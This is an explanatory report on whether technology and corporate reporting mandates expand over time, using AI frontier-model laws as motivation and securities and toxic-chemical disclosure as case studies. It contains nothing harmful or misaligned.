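# Do technology reporting mandates expand over time, and what limits their growth?

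## What does the ratchet claim say, and how can it be tested?

A reporting mandate is a legal duty to give specified information to a government body, the public or both. For example, companies that sell shares to the public must file annual accounts, factories must report how much of certain chemicals they release, and organisations that lose personal data must notify a regulator. Critics complain that such duties, once they exist, tend to grow and seldom shrink. This is called the ratchet claim, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction, and it has become a common objection to reporting rules for advanced AI models.

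A reporting mandate requires a company to give an agency information about what it does, while a licence is permission it needs before acting, and a conduct rule governs how it acts. A firm that stores chemicals, for example, might need a licence to open a warehouse, and a conduct rule might require it to keep the chemicals below a certain temperature. Under a reporting mandate alone, it can run the warehouse as it likes, provided it tells the agency what is inside. Real statutes mix all three, and the categories can overlap. An agency that can reject a report as inadequate and halt the firm's work until it receives a better one has something close to a licensing power.

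California and New York have enacted reporting laws for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The stated concern is catastrophic risk, which California's law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

A claim that a mandate has grown should specify how, and five dimensions cover most of what legislators change. Coverage is which firms, facilities, products or models the mandate applies to. Content is what a report must include. Frequency is how often reports are due, whether on a schedule or when an event triggers one, such as an accident, a sale or a training run. Audience is who receives the information, either an agency in confidence or the public. Consequence is what can follow from filing a report or failing to file one, such as a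 penalty, an audit or a refusal of approval.

The dimensions of a reporting mandate, such as its coverage and its audience, can change independently. If a legislature exempts small warehouses and puts large ones' inventories online, it cuts coverage but widens the audience. The owner of a small warehouse would call this a contraction, though a large firm with trade secrets would disagree.

### Three claims under one name

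The ratchet claim can mean any of three things. The growth claim is that mandates get larger over time. The asymmetry claim is that expansions outnumber contractions and last longer. The purpose claim is that mandates stop addressing the problem that justified them and come to serve other purposes.

Evidence for one claim can be evidence against another. Suppose one reform doubles a mandate's coverage, and its form then loses a few items every few years for four decades. The mandate may still be larger than at the start, as the growth claim predicts, even though contractions far outnumber expansions. A law can also gain reporters for sixty years while serving only its original stated purpose. If the reporters and the form stay the same but officials start using the answers for tax collection, only the purpose claim holds.

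Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), two law professors, made the asymmetry claim about disclosure duties. They argue that lawmakers act on "trouble stories", such as the swindled consumer or the patient who died, and that these stories create pressure only for more regulation, because the people who bear a rule's burdens remain anonymous. Disclosure is also easy to vote for because it costs the treasury almost nothing and doesn't restrict prices or products. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders disclose the cost of credit. When a disclosure fails to prevent the next trouble story, lawmakers tend to conclude that the form needs another item.

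Ben-Shahar and Schneider state their conclusion in two ways. In one passage, the scope of mandates "ratchets ever up, never down". A few pages later, mandates "tend to grow and rarely shrink". A single repeal would refute the first version, but testing the second requires counting how often mandates grow and shrink. They reach both versions by reasoning about incentives, and their examples are mostly notices to individuals, such as consent forms for patients, privacy policies, and the warnings police read to suspects. Company reports go to agencies with trained staff who read them for a living, so the argument applies to them only in part, though the one-sidedness of trouble stories probably does apply.

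### Higgs and the crisis ratchet

The best-known ratchet theory in political economy comes from the economist Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traced the growth of American government through two world wars and the Great Depression. Coyne's *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* (2024) describes its five stages. Government first grows along a normal path. In a crisis, citizens call on the government to act, and it expands. The expansion then peaks. Afterwards, the government drops some of its emergency measures. Finally, growth settles into a new normal path, higher than the one government would have followed without the crisis. The ratchet effect is the gap between those two paths. Ideology matters both before and after the expansion, because the public must already believe that government ought to act, and the experience of emergency measures then changes what people regard as its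 proper role.

Higgs's model includes retrenchment after a crisis, so a contraction does not refute it. Even a fall back to the pre-crisis level would not, because Higgs compares the outcome with the path government would have followed without the crisis, which nobody can observe. Some weeks after the September 11 attacks, Hanke and Higgs (2001) argued in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that crises shift the trend line of government's size and scope upwards.

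Comparisons between countries give the ratchet claim limited support. Tyler Cowen, in a critique that Econlib (2014) reproduced, pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, examined financial and economic crises in 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and found that their effects on the size and scope of government were generally statistically insignificant. If anything, regulation decreased after inflation and currency crises. Bjørnskov and Rode studied 68 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that the response depends on who governs, with crises bringing more interventionist policy under centrist and left-wing governments.

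Higgs had answered such critics in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), a post on History News Network. He complained that economists treat his hypothesis as one about government spending, when he had always meant the scope and power of government too, which are not recorded in a tidy series of numbers. He also said he was not proposing a law that holds in every country and period. He is right about scope, since a small agency with a small budget can hold wide powers, although Young and Bologna tried to measure scope and still found little evidence of a ratchet. But a ratchet that shows up in no data series and need not operate in any given case is not much use for predicting what will happen to one reporting law. Reporting mandates are a better place to look for a ratchet than government as a whole, because changes in their scope are usually recorded in dated amendments.

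### Ball's argument about an AI regulator

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. His template was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models that the governor later vetoed, but he meant the argument to apply to any agency that regulates AI models rather than how people use them. Ball's ratchet can start without a crisis. He assumes only that over ten or twenty years AI will clash with the economic interests of politically powerful groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators feel pressure from those groups.

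Ball's scenario begins with an agency that has little to do. SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certifications from developers, with no power to approve or refuse a model. If terrorists started using AI for attacks, Ball expects that the FBI would step in and the state attorney general would sue the developer. If they did not, he thinks the Division's staff would have only some filing to do and would be eager to prove their worth.

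Ball then imagines pressure from outside the Division. Parents teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and a teachers' union treats this as an emergency. The lessons run on the same general-purpose models that the Division oversees, so legislators and the union ask it whether the models are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. The Division has no authority over these matters, but it has the expertise, and legislators control its budget.

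Staff now reread the certifications on file less generously. The bill required developers to "reasonably assure" the safety of a model, and since experts disagree about good practice, an official who wants to find a certification inadequate probably can. The Division sends a stern letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena or a lawsuit. In the next session, legislators reward the Division with new powers and more staff.

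The last step is a lower threshold. Ball's concern is how the rules could grow later, since "regulation does not spin out of control on day one". Under the version of the bill he discussed, the Division covered a new foundation model only if training it cost at least $100 million. For a fine-tuned version of such a model, meaning one trained further for a particular use, the only test was the amount of computing, and the Division could change that amount at will. Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting the amount low enough to cover virtually any model useful in education or legal services.

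This scenario is hypothetical, and Ball names no agency that has gone through every step. The ending follows only if all the steps happen, and two of them depend heavily on how the law is drafted. The severe rereading is possible because the bill based the certificate on a safety standard, which is a rule about conduct. An agency that may check only whether a report arrived and is complete and true has far less to reinterpret. The lower threshold is possible because the bill gave the Division delegated authority, the power to change a mandate's scope by rule. Without that authority, wider coverage would require a new statute. The remaining steps, the idle staff and the outside pressure, are harder to prevent through drafting.

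In a comment below the essay, a reader shared Ball's worries and agreed that the new agency would give in to pressure, but asked what would happen without one. The reader argued that after a scandal involving AI, politicians would legislate in a moral panic, and the result would probably be broader and worse than a small rule passed calmly beforehand, with the same bad incentives. The reader would have preferred a federal law that ruled out such abuses altogether, and saw minimal regulation as the next best option.

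The reply disputes Ball's baseline, not his mechanism. Any growth counts against passing a small mandate if the alternative is no mandate, but if the alternative is a large mandate two years later, a small one that doubles may still be better. Neither Ball nor the commenter offers evidence about which alternative is more likely, and, as with Higgs's theory, the path policy would otherwise have taken can't be observed. One could compare what two jurisdictions passed after the same scandal, where one already had a modest mandate and the other had none.

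### Enacted expansion and threshold drift

A mandate can grow because somebody decided that it should, or because the world changed around a fixed text. Enacted expansion is growth through a deliberate change in a law, a rule or official guidance. Threshold drift is growth or shrinkage in coverage while the legal text stays the same, because prices, firms or technology change. A simple identity helps to tell them apart:

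$$\text{burden} = \text{covered entities} \times \text{reports per entity} \times \text{hours per report}$$

Suppose a law requires one report a year from every warehouse holding chemicals worth more than $1 million. At first the law covers 100 warehouses, and each report takes 10 hours.

| What happens | Covered entities | Reports per entity per year | Hours per report | Burden in hours per year |
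|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chemical prices rise, text unchanged | 150 | 1 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Legislature asks for two reports a year | 100 | 2 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Both of these | 150 | 2 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Legislature doubles the threshold and asks for four reports a year | 60 | 4 | 10 | 2,400 |
| Firms buy better software, text unchanged | 100 | 1 | 6 | 600 |

When prices rise, the burden goes up by half without any new legislation. An indexed threshold, which adjusts automatically by a formula, would have prevented much of this if the formula tracked chemical prices. Drift can also reduce the burden, for instance if prices fall or the industry merges into fewer sites. A threshold set in computing operations can drift too, since cheaper computing lets more developers cross it.

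If prices rise and the legislature also asks for a second report, the burden triples, but there is no single way to divide the 2,000 extra hours between the two causes. Applying the old text to the new set of warehouses gives 500 hours from drift and 1,500 from the legislature. Applying the new text to the old warehouses gives 1,000 from each. Ratios avoid this problem because they are the same in either calculation. Drift multiplied the burden by 1.5 and the amendment multiplied it by 2, so together they tripled it.

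The row with the doubled threshold shows that a contraction in coverage does not necessarily reduce the total burden. The legislature exempted 40 of the 100 warehouses from reporting, and the total burden still rose by 140 per cent. The identity also leaves out audience and consequence. If the agency starts to publish the reports, or if the fine for a late one rises from $500 to $5 million, the hours do not change. One has to read the law to track those dimensions, which matter most in Ball's story before the threshold falls.

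### Four ways to get the wrong answer

The number of firms that must report can rise because the economy grows, even if the law does not expand. If the number of warehouses in a country doubles while the mandate still covers one in ten, the number that must report also doubles. The share of firms that must report is therefore a better measure of the mandate's reach than the count.

Companies also pad their reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that where a standard is vague, firms that fear enforcement "will seek safety in overbroad disclosures". A filing may therefore double in length without any new requirement, so page counts are a poor measure of what the law requires. Vague rules are still partly responsible for padding, since clearer ones would produce less of it. The best approach is to count required items and measure length separately.

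Survivorship bias is a subtler problem. If a legislature creates ten mandates in one year, repeals four within a decade and adds to the other six, a historian fifty years later will find six old mandates, each larger than when it was created, and may never learn of the four that were repealed. Cuts within a surviving mandate can also go unnoticed, because items that an agency has deleted no longer appear on the current form.

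The choice of cases can also predetermine the answer. Securities disclosure, environmental reporting, export controls and data protection are famous partly because they became large, so growth in all four would be weak evidence about reporting mandates in general and couldn't show how often mandates grow. But a cut to any of the four would refute the claim that mandates are never cut back. Since each has a long record of amendments, they can also show under what conditions legislators cut a mandate back and how long the cuts lasted.

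### Why counting all policies does not settle it

One body of research avoids selecting convenient cases by counting every policy in a field. In *Policy Accumulation*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2019) compared environmental, social and morality policy (rules on matters such as gambling, prostitution and abortion) across developed democracies. They claim that accumulation, in which governments produce policies faster than they terminate them, is universal, and they chose fields of very different age and complexity as a hard test of that claim. Researchers using this approach count pairs, each made up of a target, such as carbon dioxide from industrial plants, and an instrument that acts on it, such as an emission standard or a tax. They read through a country's legislation and record which pairs are in force each year.

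The figures come from follow-up studies that use the same method. *Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) covered environmental policy in 21 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, with 48 possible targets and a dozen types of instrument. The average country had 40 target-instrument pairs in force in 1976 and 115 in 2020, when the number ranged from 46 in Japan to 230 in France. *Do parties matter for policy accumulation?* (Fernández‐I‐Marín, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) found slower growth in social policy, an older field where budgets have been under pressure for decades. Across 22 countries, the average was about 10.3 pairs in 1976 and roughly six more by 2005. Left-wing and right-wing governments added pairs at much the same rate. Countries that already had many pairs were more likely to add more, which fits the old idea that existing rules lead to new ones. Christoph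 Knill, a co-author of the 2019 book, later studied 25 countries and told the European Research Council, in *When policies pile up*, that policies were accumulating in all of them, and faster where the bodies that make policy are more separate from those that carry it out.

This is good evidence that democracies add more policies than they remove, but it does not show that the additions are a mistake. Adam and colleagues attribute accumulation largely to social progress and reject large-scale deregulation as a cure.

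These totals can't show whether a single mandate ratchets, though. A portfolio can grow from 40 pairs to 115 because legislators added 75 new policies and left the original 40 alone, or even trimmed every one of them. The method also ignores changes in a policy's settings. Fernández‐I‐Marín and colleagues explain that creating a payment to new mothers adds a pair, while raising or cutting the amount leaves the count unchanged. For a reporting mandate, the equivalent would be a higher threshold, a shorter form or a switch from quarterly to annual reports, which are the changes that a test of the ratchet claim needs to track. Total US paperwork hours have a related weakness because they add together thousands of separate forms.

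An analyst can test these claims on one mandate by listing its amendments in order and recording each one's date, the dimension it changed, the direction of the change, and whether a later change reversed it. The list should also include court rulings, exemptions and lapsed provisions, because mandates often contract in these ways and such changes attract less notice than a new statute. Drift has to be checked separately, by applying the original text to today's firms. The growth claim fails if the mandate ends up no larger on the dimensions people care about. The asymmetry claim fails if cuts are as common and as durable as additions, as one might expect if mandates erode over time or move in cycles with scandal and complaint. Testing the purpose claim requires comparing the problem named in the original law with how officials now use the reports. Those uses can depart from the original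 purpose even if the number of reporters never grows.

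## Has securities disclosure only grown?

Modern company disclosure in the United States dates from two statutes that Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to publish details of their business and finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies listed on a stock exchange to report regularly for as long as they stayed listed. Congress meant both laws to let investors judge what they were buying. It gave the SEC broad authority over the content of the reports, so the agency made many later changes without a new statute.

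| Year | Change | Dimension | Direction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Quarterly reports | Frequency | Up | Replaced by half-yearly reports in the 1950s |
| 1950s | Half-yearly reports | Frequency | Down | Reversed in 1970 |
| 1964 | Larger companies traded outside the exchanges must report | Coverage | Up | Thresholds raised several times |
| 1968 | Williams Act: buyers of large stakes must report | Coverage | Up | Widened in 1970 |
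| 1992 | Simpler forms for small companies | Content | Down | Extended in 2008 and 2018 |
| 1995 | Legal protection for honest forecasts | Consequence | Down | Still the basic rule |
| 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act: certified accounts, reports on internal controls | Content, consequence | Up | Partly withdrawn for smaller companies |
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act: conflict minerals, pay ratios | Content | Up | Minerals duty weakened by a court and by SEC staff |
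| 2012 | JOBS Act: higher shareholder threshold, lighter reports for new companies | Coverage, content | Down | Not reversed |
| 2018–2020 | Simplification of company reports | Content | Mostly down | Further cuts proposed in 2026 |
| 2023 | Reports of serious cyber incidents | Content, frequency | Up | In effect from December 2023 |
| 2024 | Climate disclosures | Content | Up on paper | Never took effect |

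The table does not include audience because these reports have always been public, although online filing made them much easier to obtain in the 1990s.

### Who has to report

Before 1964, a company could often avoid regular reports by staying off the exchanges and letting dealers trade its shares "over the counter". Congress closed most of this gap that year by covering any company with more than $1 million in assets and at least 500 shareholders of record (750 for the first two years). The SEC later raised the asset threshold in steps, reaching $10 million in 1996. This tenfold increase narrowed the requirement in real terms, because consumer prices had risen only about fivefold. The threshold has stayed at $10 million while prices have roughly doubled, so it is now worth about what $1 million was in 1964, and inflation has reversed the narrowing.

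The shareholder threshold, by contrast, became easier for companies to stay below. Investors increasingly held their shares through brokers, and the rules count a broker as one holder of record however many clients it has. A company could therefore have thousands of investors and still have fewer than 500 holders of record. In 2012 the JOBS Act, which Congress passed to help young companies raise money, increased the threshold to 2,000 holders, as long as fewer than 500 of them lack the wealth or expertise to count as "accredited" investors. The act also excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. Fast-growing technology companies, including Facebook, had been reaching the old limit.

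The Williams Act of 1968 extended disclosure requirements to investors who buy large stakes. Anyone who acquired more than 10% of a company's shares had to disclose who they were, where the money came from and what they planned to do, so that a takeover could not proceed in secret. Two years later Congress cut the threshold to 5%. Ball fears a similar pattern for AI, in which a mandate starts with a high threshold that legislators soon lower. But Congress has kept the Williams Act threshold at 5% for more than half a century.

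Rising share prices have done more than legislation to widen a related duty. Since 1975, investment managers with at least $100 million in US shares have had to report their holdings every quarter. The threshold stayed the same while share prices rose sharply, and the number of managers filing grew from about 300 to more than 5,000 by 2018. In 2020 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion. Investors and listed companies objected because they used the reports, and the agency did not adopt the change.

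Companies can also avoid a mandate by staying private. Disclosure rules have grown, but they now cover fewer companies. The number of listed US companies fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024. Sales of securities under Regulation D, the most commonly used exemption from registration, rose from $588 billion in 2009 to nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025. The SEC's current leadership blames the decline in listings on the burden of disclosure, while its critics point to looser rules for private fundraising.

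### What large companies gained and small ones lost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's reports personally. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The Act also required companies to report on their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

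Lawmakers imposed the auditor's opinion broadly after a scandal, but it was expensive, especially for small companies. The SEC postponed it for them several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest in the Dodd-Frank Act, a post-crisis statute that also gave larger companies several new things to report. The JOBS Act then exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted another group with low revenues.

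The SEC and Congress have also eased other requirements for smaller and newer companies. In 1992 the SEC created simpler forms for companies with revenues below $25 million. In 2008 it offered lighter requirements to companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and in 2018 it raised that limit to $250 million. A company below the limit can provide two years of audited results instead of three and describe the pay of fewer executives. The JOBS Act gave similar relief to new companies with revenues below $1 billion, a threshold that the SEC adjusts for inflation every five years.

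Large companies have had smaller cuts. Between 2018 and 2020 the SEC deleted items that duplicated accounting standards and dropped a table of five years' financial data. It also raised the threshold for reporting environmental lawsuits brought by a government from $100,000 to $300,000 or, within limits, a higher figure the company chooses. The old threshold dated from 1982, so some of the increase made up for inflation. In the same round of simplification, the SEC also required companies to report more about their employees and, if their risk factors ran to more than 15 pages, to summarize them in up to two pages.

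Disclosure requirements began expanding again in 2023 with the cyber-incident rule. A company must describe a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general finds that publication would endanger national security or public safety. It must also explain each year how it manages cyber risks.

### Materiality and the ways around it

The word "material" has a settled meaning in securities law. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a company had asked its shareholders to approve a sale without telling them certain facts about the buyer's influence over it. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider it important, and the justices worried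 that this lower standard would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". In 1988 the Court applied the test to decisions to buy and sell shares, adding that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size.

The materiality test has kept some subjects out of company reports. In the 1970s environmental lawyers petitioned the SEC to require extensive data on pollution and equal employment. The agency largely refused, in part because few investors seemed likely to use such data, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1979. The test has been much less effective at keeping reports short. Companies must report many items, including executive pay, whether or not they are material. SEC rules also require companies to add any material fact needed to keep their other statements from being misleading. And because a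 company can be sued for omitting a fact but seldom for including a trivial one, its lawyers have good reason to include facts that may not be material.

Materiality does not bind Congress either, because the test comes from the courts' reading of existing law and from the SEC's own rules, and a later statute can override both. The Dodd-Frank Act did this for conflict minerals, which are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold whose sale may finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company whose products need these minerals must investigate where they came from and report publicly, even if the amounts make no difference to its profits. Congress's stated concern was violence in the region, and the SEC acknowledged when it wrote the rule that the intended benefits were social, unlike the investor protection it normally pursued. The pay-ratio rule, which requires a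 company to compare its chief executive's pay with that of its median employee, has no materiality test either. Usefulness to investors was hardly the main reason for the minerals rule, though one can defend both rules as useful to some investors.

Legislators had a practical reason to use securities law for social disclosures. The SEC already had forms, a public filing system and penalties, and thousands of companies already reported to it, so legislators didn't need to create a new agency.

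Weakening the minerals duty proved easier than repealing it. A federal appeals court held in 2014, and again in 2015, that forcing companies to say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their freedom of speech. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the more demanding investigation and report. The statute and the basic filing requirement remained. Dodd-Frank also requires oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. A court struck down the SEC's first rule on these payments and Congress cancelled the second, but the agency still had to write a third in 2020 because the statute was in force.

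The SEC's climate rule had no such statute behind it. The agency adopted the rule in March 2024 as a way to inform investors, and the final version required only larger companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and only if the figures were material. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within weeks. Under new leadership, the agency stopped defending the rule in court in 2025 and proposed rescinding it in June 2026, as 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* describes. Public pension managers objected that the rule would give them information they could not always get elsewhere (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A group of state financial officers welcomed the plan, and West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* put the estimated savings at more than $7.9 billion. Those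 savings are future costs avoided, since the rule never applied to anyone. The rule is therefore better described as a failed expansion than as a contraction. American companies still have no general federal duty to report on climate, unlike large companies in the European Union.

### Why annual reports doubled in length

The best evidence on content comes from *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017). It examines 75,991 10-Ks, the annual reports that US public companies file with the SEC, from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Words in sentences repeated verbatim within the same report rose from about 800 to almost 3,300. The increase persisted when the researchers followed a constant set of companies and when they allowed for size, complexity and losses. BloombergQuint reported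 a different count, in which the typical 10-K grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but both show large, sustained growth.

Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method to find out what the extra words were about. The method groups words that often occur together into topics. They chose 150 topics, partly by testing whether research assistants could spot a word that did not belong in a list. Of these topics, three grew far more than the rest.

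| Topic | Growth in median length, in words | Main requirement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment (what assets are currently worth) | 4,317 | Accounting standard in force from late 2007 |
| Internal controls | 2,216 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Risk factors | 2,093 | SEC rule of 2005 |
| Customer accounts, the next largest | 590 | None identified |

Dyer and colleagues conclude that the top three topics account for virtually all of the increase, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. The three rows add up to about 8,600 words, roughly a third of the 26,000 or so by which the median report grew. The gap doesn't prove a mistake, because medians for separate topics need not add up to the median for whole reports. A typical company may write at length about matters that most others barely mention, so a good deal of the growth could be in text that the topic medians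 miss.

The timing suggests that new requirements set off the growth in these three topics. Text on fair value was almost absent before 2007 and jumped as the standard was introduced. Text on internal controls surged when the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements took effect. Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which faced neither the internal-control nor the risk-factor rule, and found virtually no text on either subject. Fair-value text increased abroad, though less than in the United States, and a similar accounting standard was introduced there at about the same time.

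However, the requirements do not explain all the wording. Many companies discussed risk factors in their annual reports before this became mandatory in 2005, and the amount they wrote was already rising. Companies to which a new rule was less relevant often complied with generic text. In the median report, 87% of the words about internal controls were in sentences with stock phrases, compared with 23% for subjects unrelated to compliance. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the same three researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, noted that some people blame lawyers who advise companies to disclose everything, regardless of materiality. The researchers themselves blamed a mixture of companies' choices, inefficient rules and poor coordination between the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards.

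Nobody has measured how much of the 26,000 words comes from legal duty and how much from caution. Separating the two would be hard because lawyers are cautious in response to both the duty and the risk of a lawsuit. Most likely, the rules made companies address the three subjects, while companies decided much of the length. Caution probably explains the most in the risk-factor section, where the rule sets the subject and the company judges how much to say. Yet according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, risk factors were the only one of the three additions that gave the market new information.

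Regulators have also shortened disclosure on a topic. The median length of text on internal controls reached about 3,900 words in 2006, then fell to around 2,100 after the audit regulator let auditors combine two reports into one. The number of new rules is a poor guide to their effect. Of the 44 pronouncements the accounting standard-setter issued between 1996 and 2009, only the fair-value standard accounts for much of the growth in disclosure.

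### What the SEC was trying to cut in late 2026

The SEC has already reduced the frequency of reports once. Companies filed annual reports from 1935 and quarterly ones from 1946, and then the SEC moved to half-yearly reports. *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S* (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026) dates that change to 1955, but the SEC dates it to 1953, according to *More on the SEC's Optional Semiannual Reporting Proposal* (2026). The reduction lasted at least fifteen years, until the SEC brought back quarterly reports in 1970, and they have stayed since.

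In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies choose half-yearly reports again. A company that opted in would file one interim report a year instead of three, alongside its annual report. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the aim was to encourage companies to go public and stay public (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). President Trump had called for the change, and the SEC had studied a similar one in his first term without acting on it (Quartz, 2026).

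Investors organised against the plan. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported opposition from the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly claimed in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that more than 200,000 people had sent comments, and cited an independent tracker at Ohio State that found 99% opposed. Because campaigns like this one urged people to write, the figures measure organised opposition better than public opinion. The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the proposal overstated its benefits and understated its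 harms. Even if the SEC adopts it, many companies may keep reporting quarterly. Quartz reported that asset managers expected companies to wait and see, and that companies in the S&P 500 share index must currently report quarterly.

The SEC was also trying to shorten Regulation S-K, the main list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. On November 13, 2026, it proposed to focus executive-pay disclosure on the chief executive and the finance chief and to require fewer tables. Atkins called the existing section "bloated", noting that its sub-items ran almost to the end of the alphabet. The current rules remain in force. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), companies would first have to follow the new rules in 2029 if the SEC adopted them in 2027.

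Other proposals went further. One from May would let more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size. In September the SEC proposed to drop the separate annual report to shareholders and the federal rule that makes companies publish shareholders' proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Together these would be the broadest cut in required disclosure since 1934, but an SEC plan can collapse when the agency's leadership changes, as the climate rule did.

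### A verdict on the three claims

The claim that mandates grow is largely right about securities disclosure. A large listed company reports far more than one did in 1934, does so more often, and faces heavier penalties for a false report. The exception is coverage, which widened substantially in 1964, but since then lawmakers have raised the main thresholds for having to report, and many companies have stayed private.

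The strict claim that disclosure never contracts is false. The looser version fits large companies fairly well, because the cuts they received before 2026 were modest and the biggest, the move to half-yearly reports, was later reversed. For small companies, the trend seems to have been toward less disclosure. Lawmakers granted them relief in 1992 and have repeatedly extended it, even after the frauds and the financial crisis that led to new duties for other companies.

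The claim about purpose has the least support. Most additions, from quarterly accounts to cyber incidents, concern things that could affect the value of an investment. Conflict minerals are the clear exception, and pay ratios are a partial one. Congress required both disclosures, and it could ignore the materiality test that had helped keep the SEC from adding similar requirements.

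## Has environmental reporting only grown?

Most environmental reporting laws define their scope by listing substances and industries and setting thresholds in pounds or tonnes, so their growth is easier to measure than that of securities disclosure. The Toxics Release Inventory, which records chemical pollution from American industry, has expanded for most of four decades. The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program also expanded, but in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending most of it. The European Union passed a law that would have roughly quadrupled the number of companies reporting on sustainability, then cut the number below its original level before most of the newly covered companies had filed a report.

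### Toxic chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Most of the act deals with preparing for chemical accidents, but one section created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of what factories release into the air, water and land in an ordinary year. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) describes the inventory as a compromise between senators and campaigners, who wanted it, and manufacturers and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who did not. Companies could choose how to estimate their releases, and did not have to report how much of a chemical they used overall or how many people it might harm.

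The first list had more than 300 chemicals and 20 chemical categories, according to EPA's *Hazard Information on Toxic Chemicals Added to EPCRA Section 313*. Only manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees had to report. A factory that used a listed chemical, for instance as a cleaning solvent, had to report if it used more than 10,000 pounds a year. For making or processing a chemical, Congress wrote the first expansion into the original act, which lowered the threshold from 75,000 pounds in 1987 to 50,000 in 1988 and 25,000 from 1989.

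| First reporting year | Change | Direction | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Threshold for making or processing a chemical reaches 25,000 pounds | Up | Schedule in the 1986 act |
| 1991 | Data on recycling and treatment of waste | Up | Act of Congress |
| 1994 | Federal facilities must report | Up | President's executive order |
| 1995 | 286 chemicals and categories added | Up | EPA rule |
| 1995 | Short form for small quantities | Down | EPA rule |
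| 1998 | Seven industries added | Up | EPA rule |
| 2000 | Much lower thresholds for persistent toxins | Up | EPA rule |
| 2006 | Short form opened to larger quantities | Down | EPA rule, reversed by Congress in 2009 |
| 2020 | 172 PFAS added | Up | Act of Congress |
| 2021 onwards | More PFAS added most years | Up | Automatic listing |
| 2022 | Natural gas processing plants added | Up | Petition, then EPA rule |
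| 2023 | 12 chemicals added | Up | Petition, then EPA rule |

The 1986 act let EPA add chemicals and industries and revise thresholds, and EPA used this authority to make the largest changes. Its 1994 rule nearly doubled the list of chemicals. For 1998, it added industries including metal mining, coal mining and electric utilities, which extended the inventory well beyond manufacturing.

The next expansion resembles what Ball fears from an AI regulator, because EPA used its authority to lower reporting thresholds drastically. Some toxins, such as mercury, persist in the environment and build up in the body, so small amounts matter. In 1999 EPA added seven such chemicals and two categories to the list and lowered the thresholds for 18 substances already on it, according to its timeline of the program (EPA 2015). The new thresholds were 100 pounds for some substances, 10 pounds for others,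 and 0.1 gram for dioxins, a highly toxic group of by-products. A factory processing one of the most persistent chemicals might have to report at 10 pounds instead of 25,000. But EPA applied these thresholds only to a small group of substances, because they persist and build up. For most chemicals on the list, the thresholds have not changed since 1989.

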